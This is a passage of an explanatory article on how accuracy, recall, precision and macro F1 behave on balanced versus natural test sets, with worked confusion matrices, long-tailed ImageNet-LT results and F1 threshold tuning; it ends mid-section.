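# Balanced and natural test sets: what accuracy and macro F1 reveal about rare classes

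## What do accuracy, recall, precision and macro F1 measure?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that check medical scans for signs of cancer. Researchers call the categories *classes*, and the class name the program gives an item is that item's *label*.

Classes seldom occur equally often. Most scans show no cancer, and most messages to a company's help desk are routine. A *rare class* makes up a small share of the data a classifier processes in use, and it is often the class people built the classifier to find. Developers measure how well a classifier works by running it on a *test set*, which contains examples whose true classes they know. The *prevalence* of a class is its share of a data set. In a *natural test set*, each class has the same prevalence as in the data the classifier processes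 in use, while a *balanced test set* has the same number of examples of every class. A classifier can score very differently on the two, largely because of how the scores are calculated.

### Classifiers and test sets

Most modern classifiers learn from examples. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes how an algorithm uses a training set of objects with known descriptions and classes to construct a rule that can classify future objects from their descriptions alone. Many of these rules first give each object a score, such as an estimated probability that a patient has cancer, and then assign every patient whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, to the cancer class. Lowering the threshold can catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. The threshold is therefore part of the classifier, and changing it produces a different classifier with different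 test results.

The test set has to stay separate from the training data, because a program can easily do well on examples it was trained on. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), in *Evaluation of text classification*, also warn against a less obvious mistake, which is to try many settings of a program and keep the one that scores best on the test set. They recommend tuning on a separate development set and, ideally, running the program on the test set only once, at the end.

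The true classes usually come from human judgement. Lewis (1991) points out in *Evaluating Text Categorization* that even professional indexers disagree on a substantial proportion of the categories they assign to documents. In the formulas below, an example's "true class" is the class recorded for it, even if that record is wrong.

In some tasks, an item can have several labels or none. For example, a news story can be about both wheat and shipping, and a common approach is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each topic. The simpler case, where every item belongs to exactly one class and receives exactly one label, is enough to show how the class mix affects a score.

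### One classifier, two confusion matrices

Take a classifier that sorts incoming messages as routine, complaint or threat. Its behaviour is as follows:

- Of routine messages, it labels 96% routine, 3% complaint and 1% threat.
- Of complaints, it labels 15% routine, 84% complaint and 1% threat.
- Of threats, it labels 50% routine, 20% complaint and 30% threat.

Suppose 90% of the messages in use are routine, 9% are complaints and 1% are threats. A natural test set of 10,000 messages then has 9,000 routine messages, 900 complaints and 100 threats. Multiplying these counts by the percentages above gives a *confusion matrix*, a table that shows how many messages from each true class received each label.

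**Natural test set, 10,000 messages**

| True class | Labelled routine | Labelled complaint | Labelled threat | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 8,640 | 270 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Complaint | 135 | 756 | 9 | 900 |
| Threat | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 8,825 | 1,046 | 129 | 10,000 |

A balanced test set of 1,000 messages per class gives this confusion matrix:

**Balanced test set, 3,000 messages**

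| True class | Labelled routine | Labelled complaint | Labelled threat | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 960 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Complaint | 150 | 840 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Threat | 500 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,610 | 1,070 | 320 | 3,000 |

Both tables show the same classifier, with no retraining or change of threshold between the two tests. They differ only in the number of messages in each row. In both tests, the classifier labels half of all threats "routine" (50 out of 100 in the natural set and 500 out of 1,000 in the balanced set).

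The example is simpler than real data because it leaves out chance variation between samples and assumes that the threats in the two sets are equally hard to recognize.

Each row here stands for a true class and each column for a label. The diagonal from top left to bottom right counts the correct labels, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. The layout varies between publications. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), for example, puts the labels in the rows and the true classes in the columns. Anyone calculating recall or precision from a published matrix should check its layout first, because mixing up rows and columns swaps the two scores.

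### Accuracy, recall and precision

*Accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the classifier labels correctly:

accuracy = sum of the diagonal cells ÷ number of test examples

It is a single figure for the whole table, and each example has the same weight in it. Recall and precision, by contrast, belong to one class at a time. *Recall* is the share of a class's true examples that the classifier labels correctly, and *precision* is the share of the examples with a given label that truly belong to that class:

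recall of a class = its diagonal cell ÷ its row total

precision of a class = its diagonal cell ÷ its column total

The row total, the number of test examples of the class, is also known as its *support*.

In the natural test set, the complaint row of the table has 900 messages. The classifier labeled 756 of them correctly, so recall for complaints is 756 ÷ 900 = 84%, the percentage in the description of the classifier. Precision is calculated from the complaint column, which has the 1,046 messages that the classifier labeled as complaints. Of these, 756 were complaints, so precision is 756 ÷ 1,046, or about 72.3%. The other 290 were 270 routine messages and 20 threats.

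Someone who sends in a complaint cares about recall, the chance that the program will recognize it. The staff who handle messages labelled "complaint" care about precision, the share of those messages that are complaints. Recall estimates the probability of the label given the class, and precision estimates the probability of the class given the label.

Recall and precision are each easy to raise alone. A classifier that labelled every message a complaint would have 100% recall for complaints but only 9% precision on the natural set. One that labelled only the most obvious complaints could have very high precision but miss nearly all complaints. Lewis therefore holds that a meaningful evaluation needs recall together with either precision or a measure called fallout.

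Fallout is an older name for the *false positive rate*, the share of examples outside a class that wrongly receive its label:

false positive rate of a class = wrong uses of its label ÷ test examples outside the class

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the shortfall in precision (1 − precision), since both count the same mistakes. In the natural set, 290 messages are wrongly labelled as complaints. They make up 27.7% of the 1,046 messages labelled as complaints, which is the shortfall in precision, and 3.2% of the 9,100 messages that are not complaints, which is the false positive rate.

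### F1 and the macro averages

*F1* combines the precision P and the recall R of one class in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two differ, it lies below their ordinary average, closer to the smaller one. Chinchor (1992), in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, compares a system that has 50% recall and 50% precision with one that has 20% recall and 80% precision. The ordinary average is 50% for both, but F1 is 0.50 for the first and 0.32 for the second. Chinchor wanted a single measure to behave this way.

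The same score also follows directly from the counts:

F1 of a class = 2 × its diagonal cell ÷ (its row total + its column total)

For complaints in the natural set this is 1,512 ÷ 1,946, or about 0.78. The count form makes it easier to see that, as Opitz notes, F1 does not depend on how the errors for a class divide between missed examples and false alarms. The classifier missed 144 complaints and applied the label wrongly 290 times. If it had missed 290 and raised 144 false alarms, still with 756 correct labels, the F1 would be the same. The formula also leaves out the 8,810 messages that were not complaints and did not receive the label, whereas accuracy and the false positive rate both depend on such cases.

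Precision is undefined when a classifier never assigns a label, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This can easily happen with a rare class. Lewis reports two remedies from work on search engines, counting the result as 1 or leaving the case out, but neither was entirely satisfactory. The count form of F1 is still defined as long as the test set contains at least one example of the class. In that case F1 is zero because the diagonal cell is zero.

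A macro average turns the scores of the separate classes into one figure for the classifier. With K classes,

macro recall = sum of the K recalls ÷ K

macro F1 = sum of the K F1 scores ÷ K

In the message example K is 3, so the threat class counts for a third of each average whether the test set contains 100 threats or 1,000. Many authors call macro recall *balanced accuracy*. Opitz interprets it as an estimate of the chance that the classifier correctly labels an example drawn by picking a class at random and then picking an example at random from that class. Accuracy estimates the same chance for an example picked at random from the whole test set. Macro F1 has no equally simple interpretation, and some papers use the name for another formula, the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall.

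### Where F1 and macro-averaging came from

Precision and recall became standard measures in information retrieval, the study of systems that search collections of documents. A search has one class of interest, the documents relevant to the query. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system finds, and precision is the share of found documents that are relevant. According to van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* (1979), Cyril Cleverdon had listed both by 1966 among six measurable qualities of a retrieval system.

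Two numbers make it awkward to rank systems, and researchers proposed many ways to merge them. Van Rijsbergen considered many of these proposals ad hoc and tried to derive a measure from stated assumptions about what users want. One assumption was that a user who gives up some precision for a gain in recall becomes less willing to repeat the trade as recall rises. Another was that users may differ in how much they value each. The result was an effectiveness measure called E, on which lower values are better:

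E = 1 − 1 ÷ (α/P + (1 − α)/R)

The weight α runs from 0, where only recall matters, to 1, where only precision does. When α is one half, E is the number of documents that are relevant or retrieved but not both, divided by the number of relevant documents plus the number of retrieved ones. F1 is 1 minus this value. The derivation makes the assumptions explicit, but van Rijsbergen acknowledged that it does not show E to be the only acceptable measure.

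The version with higher values for better systems gained its name in 1992 at the fourth Message Understanding Conference, or MUC-4, an evaluation of programs that extracted facts about terrorist incidents from text. Chinchor presented it there as "van Rijsbergen's F-measure", with the formula

F = (β² + 1)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

in which β is the importance of recall relative to precision. Setting β to 1 gives F1. The letter was apparently an accident. Christen and colleagues cite a recollection, passed on by David Lewis, that the MUC-4 organizers had mistaken a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for the measure.

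Christen and colleagues criticise the way F1 spread from search into text classification, computer vision and medicine, often with no justification beyond custom. They accept that it suits problems with one small class of interest and a very large remainder, where correct decisions about the remainder would dominate other scores. They consider it a poor fit where mistakes on both classes matter. Macro F1 partly meets this objection because it treats each class in turn as the class of interest.

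Macro-averaging also began with search queries. Micro-averaging pools the decisions from all queries in one table and computes a score from it, while macro-averaging computes a score for each query and averages the scores. Lewis explains that retrieval researchers favoured the macro average partly because it gives every user's query equal weight. Recall from a pooled table would depend too heavily on the users who wanted many documents.

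Lewis then applied the idea to text categorization, with categories in place of queries. Most evaluations at the time pooled their decisions, but Lewis thought the better choice depended on the purpose. If a program routes documents to a company's divisions and every division is equally important, the macro average is more informative. If it indexes documents for a search system, and users ask for each category about as often as it occurs, pooling is more suitable.

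The choice can change a result considerably. Manning and colleagues report that naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, had an F1 of 80% with micro-averaging and 47% with macro-averaging on 90 topics from a collection of Reuters news stories. The macro-averaged score was lower because the classifier did much worse on the small topics, some of which had only about ten training examples. When every item has exactly one class and one label, as in the message example, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy.

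## Why can high accuracy on natural data hide failure on a rare class?

The message classifier in the two tables above labels 94.3% of the natural test set correctly, but only 70.0% of the balanced one. Its recall for threats is 30% in both. Someone who saw only the 94.3% would probably think the classifier worked well, and would not learn that it misses 70 of the 100 threats. Accuracy can hide these misses because each class affects it in proportion to its share of the test set.

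### Accuracy as a weighted sum of recalls

The number of correct labels in a class is its support multiplied by its recall. Adding these products over all K classes gives the total number of correct labels, and dividing that total by the number of test examples gives accuracy. The division turns each support into a prevalence, so

accuracy = prevalence of class 1 × recall of class 1 + … + prevalence of class K × recall of class K

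Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the recalls, with the prevalences as weights. For the message classifier, the calculation is as follows:

| Class | Recall | Prevalence, natural set | Points of accuracy | Prevalence, balanced set | Points of accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 96% | 90% | 86.40 | 33.3% | 32.0 |
| Complaint | 84% | 9% | 7.56 | 33.3% | 28.0 |
| Threat | 30% | 1% | 0.30 | 33.3% | 10.0 |
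| Total | | 100% | 94.26 | 100% | 70.0 |

Threats make up 1% of the natural set, so they can add at most one percentage point to accuracy. The classifier's accuracy would be 93.96% if it missed every threat and 94.96% if it caught them all. Missing every example of a class lowers accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set, so a class that makes up one example in 1,000 can lower it by at most a tenth of a point.

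A program can even score well without telling the classes apart. If it labelled every message "routine", it would have 90% accuracy on the natural set and 33.3% on the balanced set.

Accuracy can also rank two classifiers in an order that few users would want. Suppose a second message classifier catches every threat and does as well as the first on complaints, but its recall for routine messages is 95% instead of 96%. Its accuracy on the natural set is 94.06%, below the first classifier's 94.26%. The one-point drop in recall on routine messages lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, while the 70-point gain on threats raises it by only 0.7. On the balanced set, the second classifier scores 93.0% and the first 70.0%.

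The 94.26% accuracy contains very little information about threats, although it is correct and is the figure people need for some purposes.

### What a balanced test set measures

In a balanced test set with K classes, each class has a prevalence of 1/K. Accuracy, the prevalence-weighted sum of the recalls, is then the sum of the recalls divided by K, which is macro recall.

Macro recall can also be computed on a natural test set. On the natural set of 10,000 messages, the recalls are 96%, 84% and 30%, and their unweighted average is 70.0%, the same as the accuracy on the balanced set. With real data the two results would differ somewhat by chance, but they estimate the same quantity as long as the examples of each class are equally hard to recognize in both sets.

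Researchers in the field usually assume this, and some state it explicitly. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), for example, assumes that the skewed and balanced data have the same distribution of images within each class and differ only in class proportions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Focal-SAM* and report their results as balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall.

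Calculating recall for each class therefore reveals the low recall for threats in the natural test set too, but the single accuracy figure hides it. A balanced set makes the failure harder to overlook because the poor result on threats lowers the overall score more.

On a balanced test set with three classes, missing one class completely lowers the maximum score by a third, or 33.3 points. With 1,000 classes, it lowers the maximum by only 0.1 points. A model can therefore score high on a balanced benchmark with many classes and still fail completely on several of them. An average over many rare classes is more informative than the overall score.

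### An experiment with eleven class mixes

The formula predicts that a fixed classifier's accuracy changes with the class mix while its recalls stay the same, and that the accuracy ranking of two classifiers can reverse. In *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers on many class mixes and published the results for common and rare classes separately.

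They started from the idea that the mix of classes in use may differ from both the training data and a balanced test set. Their example is a self-driving car whose developers trained its recognition model in a city, where pedestrians are common and stones on the road are rare. In the mountains, stones are common and pedestrians are rare. If the model recognizes 60% of pedestrians and 40% of stones, its accuracy is about 58% on a city test set of 500 pedestrians and 50 stones, but about 42% on a mountain test set of 50 pedestrians and 500 stones. Macro recall is 50% on both.

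The main experiment used ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. "LT" stands for "long-tailed", which means that a few classes are very common and many others are rare. ImageNet-LT has 115,846 training images, with 1,280 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Its standard test set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class.

Zhang and colleagues built ten more test sets from this balanced one. In five of them, the number of images per class falls steadily from the most common training class to the rarest, and the largest class has 2, 5, 10, 25 or 50 times as many images as the smallest. The other five reverse the order, so the rarest training classes become the most common in the test. Even the strongest skew, 50 to 1, is milder than the 256 to 1 ratio in the training data.

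They trained each model once and then ran it on all eleven test sets. Two of the models show the effect. One used ordinary *softmax* training. Softmax converts a network's scores for the classes into probabilities, and ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class for each training image. Since most of the images belong to common classes, the network becomes biased towards those classes. The other model used *Balanced Softmax*, which includes the classes' training frequencies in the calculation during training but not during prediction, so the model chooses rare classes more readily.

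**Accuracy on ImageNet-LT, in per cent**

| Class mix of the test set | Softmax | Balanced Softmax | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skewed like the training data, 50 to 1 | 66.1 | 63.2 | −2.9 |
| 25 to 1 | 63.8 | 61.9 | −1.9 |
| 10 to 1 | 60.3 | 59.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 to 1 | 56.6 | 57.2 | +0.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 52.0 | 54.4 | +2.4 |
| Uniform (balanced) | 48.0 | 52.3 | +4.3 |
| Skewed in reverse, 2 to 1 | 43.9 | 50.0 | +6.1 |
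| 5 to 1 | 38.6 | 47.0 | +8.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 34.9 | 45.0 | +10.1 |
| 25 to 1 | 30.9 | 42.3 | +11.4 |
| 50 to 1 | 27.6 | 40.8 | +13.2 |

Softmax does better than Balanced Softmax on the test sets that most resemble the training data. Balanced Softmax overtakes it between skews of 10 to 1 and 5 to 1, and its lead grows with every step from there. The accuracy of the same softmax model ranges from 66.1% to 27.6% across the test sets.

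### Recall for common and rare classes

A list of recalls for all 1,000 classes would be hard to read, so researchers sort the classes into three groups by number of training images. *Many-shot* classes have more than 100, *medium-shot* classes have 20 to 100, and *few-shot* classes have fewer than 20. Because the groups depend on the training set, a few-shot class stays few-shot even if it is among the most common classes in a reversed test set.

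Zhang and colleagues reported the accuracy within each group for five of the test sets:

**Accuracy within each group on ImageNet-LT, in per cent**

| Class mix of the test set | Softmax: many | Medium | Few | Balanced Softmax: many | Medium | Few |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like training, 50 to 1 | 67.5 | 41.7 | 14.0 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 37.5 |
| Like training, 10 to 1 | 68.2 | 40.9 | 14.0 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
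| Uniform | 68.1 | 41.5 | 14.0 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 33.4 |
| Reversed, 10 to 1 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 13.9 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 33.6 |
| Reversed, 50 to 1 | 70.9 | 41.1 | 13.8 | 66.5 | 48.4 | 33.2 |

The softmax model recognizes about 14% of the images from few-shot classes on every test set, including the one where its accuracy is 66.1%. Most of the other figures also change little across test sets. The figures that differ most are the 37.5% for few-shot classes on the first test set and the 70.9% and 66.5% for many-shot classes on the last. Each of these comes from a group with few images in that test set, so chance affects the result more.

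These figures are what the formula leads one to expect. On the uniform test set, switching from softmax to Balanced Softmax lowers recall by 4.0 points for many-shot classes and raises it by 6.7 points for medium-shot and 19.4 points for few-shot classes. The overall scores fit a split in which about 38.5% of the classes are many-shot, 48% medium-shot and 13.5% few-shot. Multiplying the three changes by these shares gives a net gain of 4.3 points, the difference in the first table. When many-shot classes supply most of the test images, their small loss outweighs the large gains elsewhere, and softmax comes out ahead. (The group figures cannot reproduce the results on the skewed sets exactly, because prevalence and recall also vary within each group.)

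The formula is an identity, so it holds for any confusion matrix. The experiment adds evidence that the recalls stay nearly constant when the class mix changes, and it shows the size of the effect in working image models. But all eleven test sets drew on the same pool of photographs, so there was little reason for the recalls to change. Rare objects photographed in actual use could be harder or easier to recognize than those in the pool.

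The exact point where one model overtakes the other is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues gave no error bars, which they describe as common practice in the field, and the differences on either side of the crossing are under one point. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, later trained each kind of model three times and tested them on the uniform set. Average accuracy was 46.0% for ordinary training and 51.0% for Balanced Softmax, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6 points between runs. This gap is about the same size as the earlier one on the balanced set, but retraining could easily reverse a difference of 0.6 or 0.8 points.

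### Other image sets and an adaptive model

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on three more image sets. The ranking of the models reverses on two of them, at different skews. On the version of CIFAR100-LT with the most uneven training data, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, softmax stays ahead until the skew falls below 5 to 1. On Places-LT, a set of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, Balanced Softmax is already ahead at 10 to 1. The skew at which the ranking reverses depends on how much recall the common classes lose and how much the rare ones gain, which both vary with the data and the model.

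On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, Balanced Softmax has the highest accuracy on every test mix. It recognizes 70.9% of images from many-shot species, 70.7% from medium-shot and 70.4% from few-shot ones. Because these recalls are so similar, changing the mix barely affects its accuracy, which stays between 70.3% and 70.8% on all the test sets. The range of mixes is narrow, however, because with only three test images per species the skew could not exceed 3 to 1.

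The paper's main purpose was to introduce SADE, a model that adapts to the class mix of its test data. SADE combines three classifiers, one that favours common classes, one that favours rare classes and one in between, and uses unlabelled test images to adjust the weight given to each. Without the adjustment, its few-shot recall on ImageNet-LT stays between 42.6% and 44.2% on the five test sets for which the paper reports results by class group. With it, few-shot recall is 33.1% on the set most skewed towards common classes and 50.7% on the set most skewed towards rare classes. The adjustment raises overall accuracy on these two sets by 3.9 and 3.3 points. Recall stays constant across class mixes only if the classifier stays the same, and SADE changes its classifier to suit the test data.

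### Newer models and the testing convention

The softmax and Balanced Softmax results come from ResNeXt-50, an older convolutional network, trained only on the ImageNet-LT training images. Models of this kind have since improved. *VICAL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 62.9% on the balanced ImageNet-LT test set with a ResNeXt-50, where SADE had scored 58.8%.

Larger gains have come from adapting CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a large collection of images paired with text. Li and colleagues tested their training method on networks trained from scratch and on CLIP. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) also adapted CLIP in *CUE*, using a method that teaches the model which classes are related. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier models.

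**Accuracy on the balanced ImageNet-LT test set, in per cent**

| Model | Overall | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax, 2021 | 48.0 | 68.1 | 41.5 | 14.0 |
| Balanced Softmax, 2021 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 33.4 |
| Focal-SAM from scratch, 2025 | 54.3 | 63.9 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Focal-SAM, all of CLIP's image network retrained, 2025 | 73.9 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 54.4 |
| Focal-SAM, small part of CLIP retrained, 2025 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
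| CUE, small part of CLIP retrained, 2026 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 73.0 |

In the best two models, the accuracy gap between many-shot and few-shot classes is about 6 or 7 points, compared with 54 for the 2021 softmax model. The mix of classes in the test set therefore affects their accuracy much less. The CUE model would score about 73% on a test set of only few-shot classes and about 80% on one of only many-shot classes. The softmax model would score 14% and 68%.

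Starting from CLIP does not automatically remove the problem. The version of Focal-SAM that retrained the whole image network still has a gap of 26 points, although its overall score is only 3.5 points below the best two models. "Few-shot" also means less for a model like CLIP than for a network trained from scratch, because it counts only the images in ImageNet-LT, and CLIP's earlier training may have included many more pictures of the same objects. *SciLT* (2026) found that adapting such pretrained models helped rare classes more than common ones on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, but brought only marginal gains on iNaturalist 2018. A large improvement on one set of rare classes may therefore not carry over to another.

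Balanced testing is still the convention in this field. In *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026) trained models on skewed data and tested them on balanced sets, and Zhu and colleagues describe a balanced test set as part of the standard protocol. Even iNaturalist 2018, whose training data is naturally skewed, has three test images of every species. Papers usually report scores for the three groups alongside the overall figure, as *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (2026) does.

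Separate scores for rare and common classes are needed because overall accuracy can fall while rare classes improve, even on a balanced test set. Terven and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their Balanced Softmax model, using batches in which every class was equally likely to appear. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy on rare (few-shot) classes rose from 38.2% to 45.1%, but accuracy on common (many-shot) classes fell from 63.6% to 54.5% and overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%.

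Their few-shot figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above. The overall scores are almost exactly the plain averages of the three group scores, which suggests that each group contains about a third of the classes. The usual few-shot group on ImageNet-LT contains only the rarest classes, roughly 14% of the total.

A published accuracy from one of these benchmarks is a macro recall, so it can differ widely from the share of correct labels on skewed data. The 2021 softmax model, for example, scored 48.0% on the benchmark but labelled 66.1% of the images correctly when the test set was skewed 50 to 1 towards the common classes.

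## Why does macro F1 change when the test set is rebalanced?

Macro recall for the message classifier is 70.0% on both test sets. Macro F1 is also an unweighted average over the three classes, and it barely changes, from 0.669 on the natural set to 0.667 on the balanced set. This is a coincidence, because the changes in F1 for individual classes happen to cancel. F1 for threats rises from 0.26 to 0.45, while F1 for routine messages falls from 0.97 to 0.74.

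### How other classes affect a class's F1

A class's F1 is twice its correct count divided by the sum of its predicted and true counts. The correct and true counts both come from the class's own row of the confusion matrix, so both double if the test set contains twice as many threats. The predicted count is a column total, so it also includes examples of other classes misclassified as this one.

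On the natural set, the classifier labels 129 messages as threats, of which 30 are actually threats, 9 are complaints and 90 are routine. It mislabels only 1% of routine messages as threats, but the set contains 90 routine messages for every threat. On the balanced set, the same 1% error rate accounts for only 10 of the 320 threat labels. Precision for threats rises from 23% to 94%, which raises F1, although recall of 30% still limits it.

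Precision for routine messages, by contrast, falls on the balanced set. On the natural set, 185 of the 8,825 "routine" labels are wrong, compared with 650 of 1,610 on the balanced set, because threats and complaints make up two thirds of the balanced set's messages.

Other class mixes show that the changes need not cancel. The table applies the classifier's fixed error rates to four mixes:

| Routine, complaint, threat | F1 routine | F1 complaint | F1 threat | Macro F1 | Macro recall |
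|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90%, 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.606 | 70.0% |
| 90%, 9%, 1% (natural) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.669 | 70.0% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.731 | 70.0% |
| One third each (balanced) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.667 | 70.0% |

Macro F1 rises as threats become more common in the test set, then falls as routine messages lose their majority. Two test sets can therefore have the same macro F1 even though every class's F1 differs between them.

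### F1 as a function of prevalence

With only two classes, positive and negative, a short formula gives the whole relationship. Let π be the prevalence of the positive class, R its recall and FPR its false positive rate. As shares of the test set, the true count is π, the correct count is πR and the predicted count is πR + (1 − π)FPR. Putting these into the count form and dividing by π gives

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R + FPR × (1 − π)/π)

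The fraction (1 − π)/π is the number of negatives per positive. It is 1 at 50% prevalence, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. For a fixed classifier, it is the only part of the formula that changes with the class mix.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculate the effect for a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Its F1 falls from 0.842 at 50% prevalence to 0.016 at 0.1%. Applying the formula to the negative class as well gives the macro F1:

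| Prevalence of positive class | F1 positive | F1 negative | Macro F1 | Macro recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.850 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.593 | 0.936 | 0.765 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.137 | 0.946 | 0.542 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.482 | 85% |

The changes do not cancel here because F1 for the negative class can rise by only about 0.09, while F1 for the positive class falls almost to zero.

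A program that labels everything positive gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set with two classes, which would be a good result for a rare class on many natural test sets. Its recall and false positive rate are both 100%, so the F1 formula reduces to 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the prevalence of the positive class. That is 0.67 at 50% prevalence and 0.02 at 1%.

The class mix can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) plotted F1 against prevalence for two classifiers and found that the curves cross. Suppose one classifier has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and a second has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate. At 50% prevalence, the first has an F1 of 0.90 and the second 0.75. At 1% prevalence, the scores are 0.15 and 0.46. The order changes at a prevalence of just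 under 15%. Brabec and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, partly because researchers could otherwise pick a prevalence at which their own method scores higher.

Another remedy is to calculate F1 at an agreed reference prevalence, whatever the mix of the test set. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) do this in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* by reweighting the false positives before calculating precision, which amounts to replacing π with the reference value in the formula above. They tested this on artificial data, with a million points per set and 30 runs, while lowering the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Ordinary F1 changed considerably even though the model was the best possible at every prevalence, while the reweighted F1 stayed nearly constant. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same correction. The corrected score is comparable across test sets, but its value still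 depends on the reference prevalence.

### The threshold that maximizes F1

The class mix matters even more when developers use F1 to set a classifier's threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier's probabilities are *calibrated*, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often examples are positive, so that, for example, 30% of the examples given a probability of 30% are positive.

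In the count form of F1, labeling one more example positive adds 1 to the denominator, because the predicted count grows by 1. If the example has probability s of being positive, the correct count grows by s on average, which adds 2s to the numerator. A fraction increases when the ratio of the two additions, here 2s to 1, is larger than the fraction itself, so labeling the example positive raises F1 if s is greater than half the current F1. A developer can label examples positive from the most to the least probable and stop when s falls to half the current F1 or below.

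*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is never above 0.5.

Under the F1-maximizing rule, the label of one example depends on the others in the batch. Lipton and colleagues describe an example with a 10% probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the rule labels the example positive. If every other example in a large batch has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the rule labels the same example negative.

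### Tuning the threshold on a balanced set

A small example shows what goes wrong when a developer tunes the threshold on a balanced set and then uses it on natural data. Suppose a threat detector gives every message a high, medium or low score. Of the threats, 50% score high, 40% medium and 10% low. Of the other messages, 1% score high, 19% medium and 80% low. The developer has three possible rules:

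| Scores labelled "threat" | Recall | False positive rate | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High only | 50% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| High and medium | 90% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.02 |

On a balanced set, the best rule is to label messages with high or medium scores as threats. If only 1% of messages were threats, this rule would flag about a fifth of all messages and have an F1 of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the stricter rule of flagging only messages with high scores.

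These choices agree with the half-of-F1 rule. On the balanced set, a message with a medium score has a 68% probability of being a threat, which is above the 43% threshold (half of the 0.86 F1). At 1% prevalence, the probability is 2%, which is below the 20% threshold (half of the 0.40 F1).

A developer who corrects the probabilities for the natural mix also has to recalculate the threshold. At 1% prevalence, even a message with a high score is a threat only 34% of the time, so correcting the probabilities but keeping the balanced set's threshold of 0.43 would flag no messages.

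The threshold that maximizes F1 may still be wrong for the task. Baygin and colleagues compared five threshold rules on artificial data with 10% positives, assuming that a missed positive costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The F1-maximizing threshold had the highest F1, 0.738, but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to give at least 95% recall had an F1 of only 0.515 but a cost of 274. The F1-maximizing threshold was 0.568, above the 0.5 limit for calibrated probabilities, which suggests that the scores were not calibrated.

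### Rare labels that the classifier cannot recognize

A classifier that gives every example the same probability has learned nothing about the class. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a classifier maximizes expected F1 by labeling every example positive, however rare the class. For a single class, the resulting F1 would be so low that nobody would use the classifier, but the problem is easy to miss in a macro average over thousands of labels.

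They found a real case while assigning subject headings to biomedical articles from their titles and abstracts. The headings came from MeSH, a standard vocabulary of 26,853 terms, and an article could have several. When they set the thresholds to maximize macro F1, the system assigned several very rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002. "Humans", a common heading that the system recognized well, had an F1 of 0.92 and a threshold of 0.46. Thresholds set to maximize micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions for all labels, did not produce such odd assignments.

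Thresholds for rare labels are also hard to estimate from data. Lipton and colleagues simulated scores unrelated to the true labels, with a million examples in each of 10,000 runs. In theory, the best rule was to label everything positive, but as the positive class became rarer, the threshold that happened to do best on the sample more often labelled almost nothing positive.

### Opitz's five properties

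Opitz compares evaluation scores by asking which of five properties they have:

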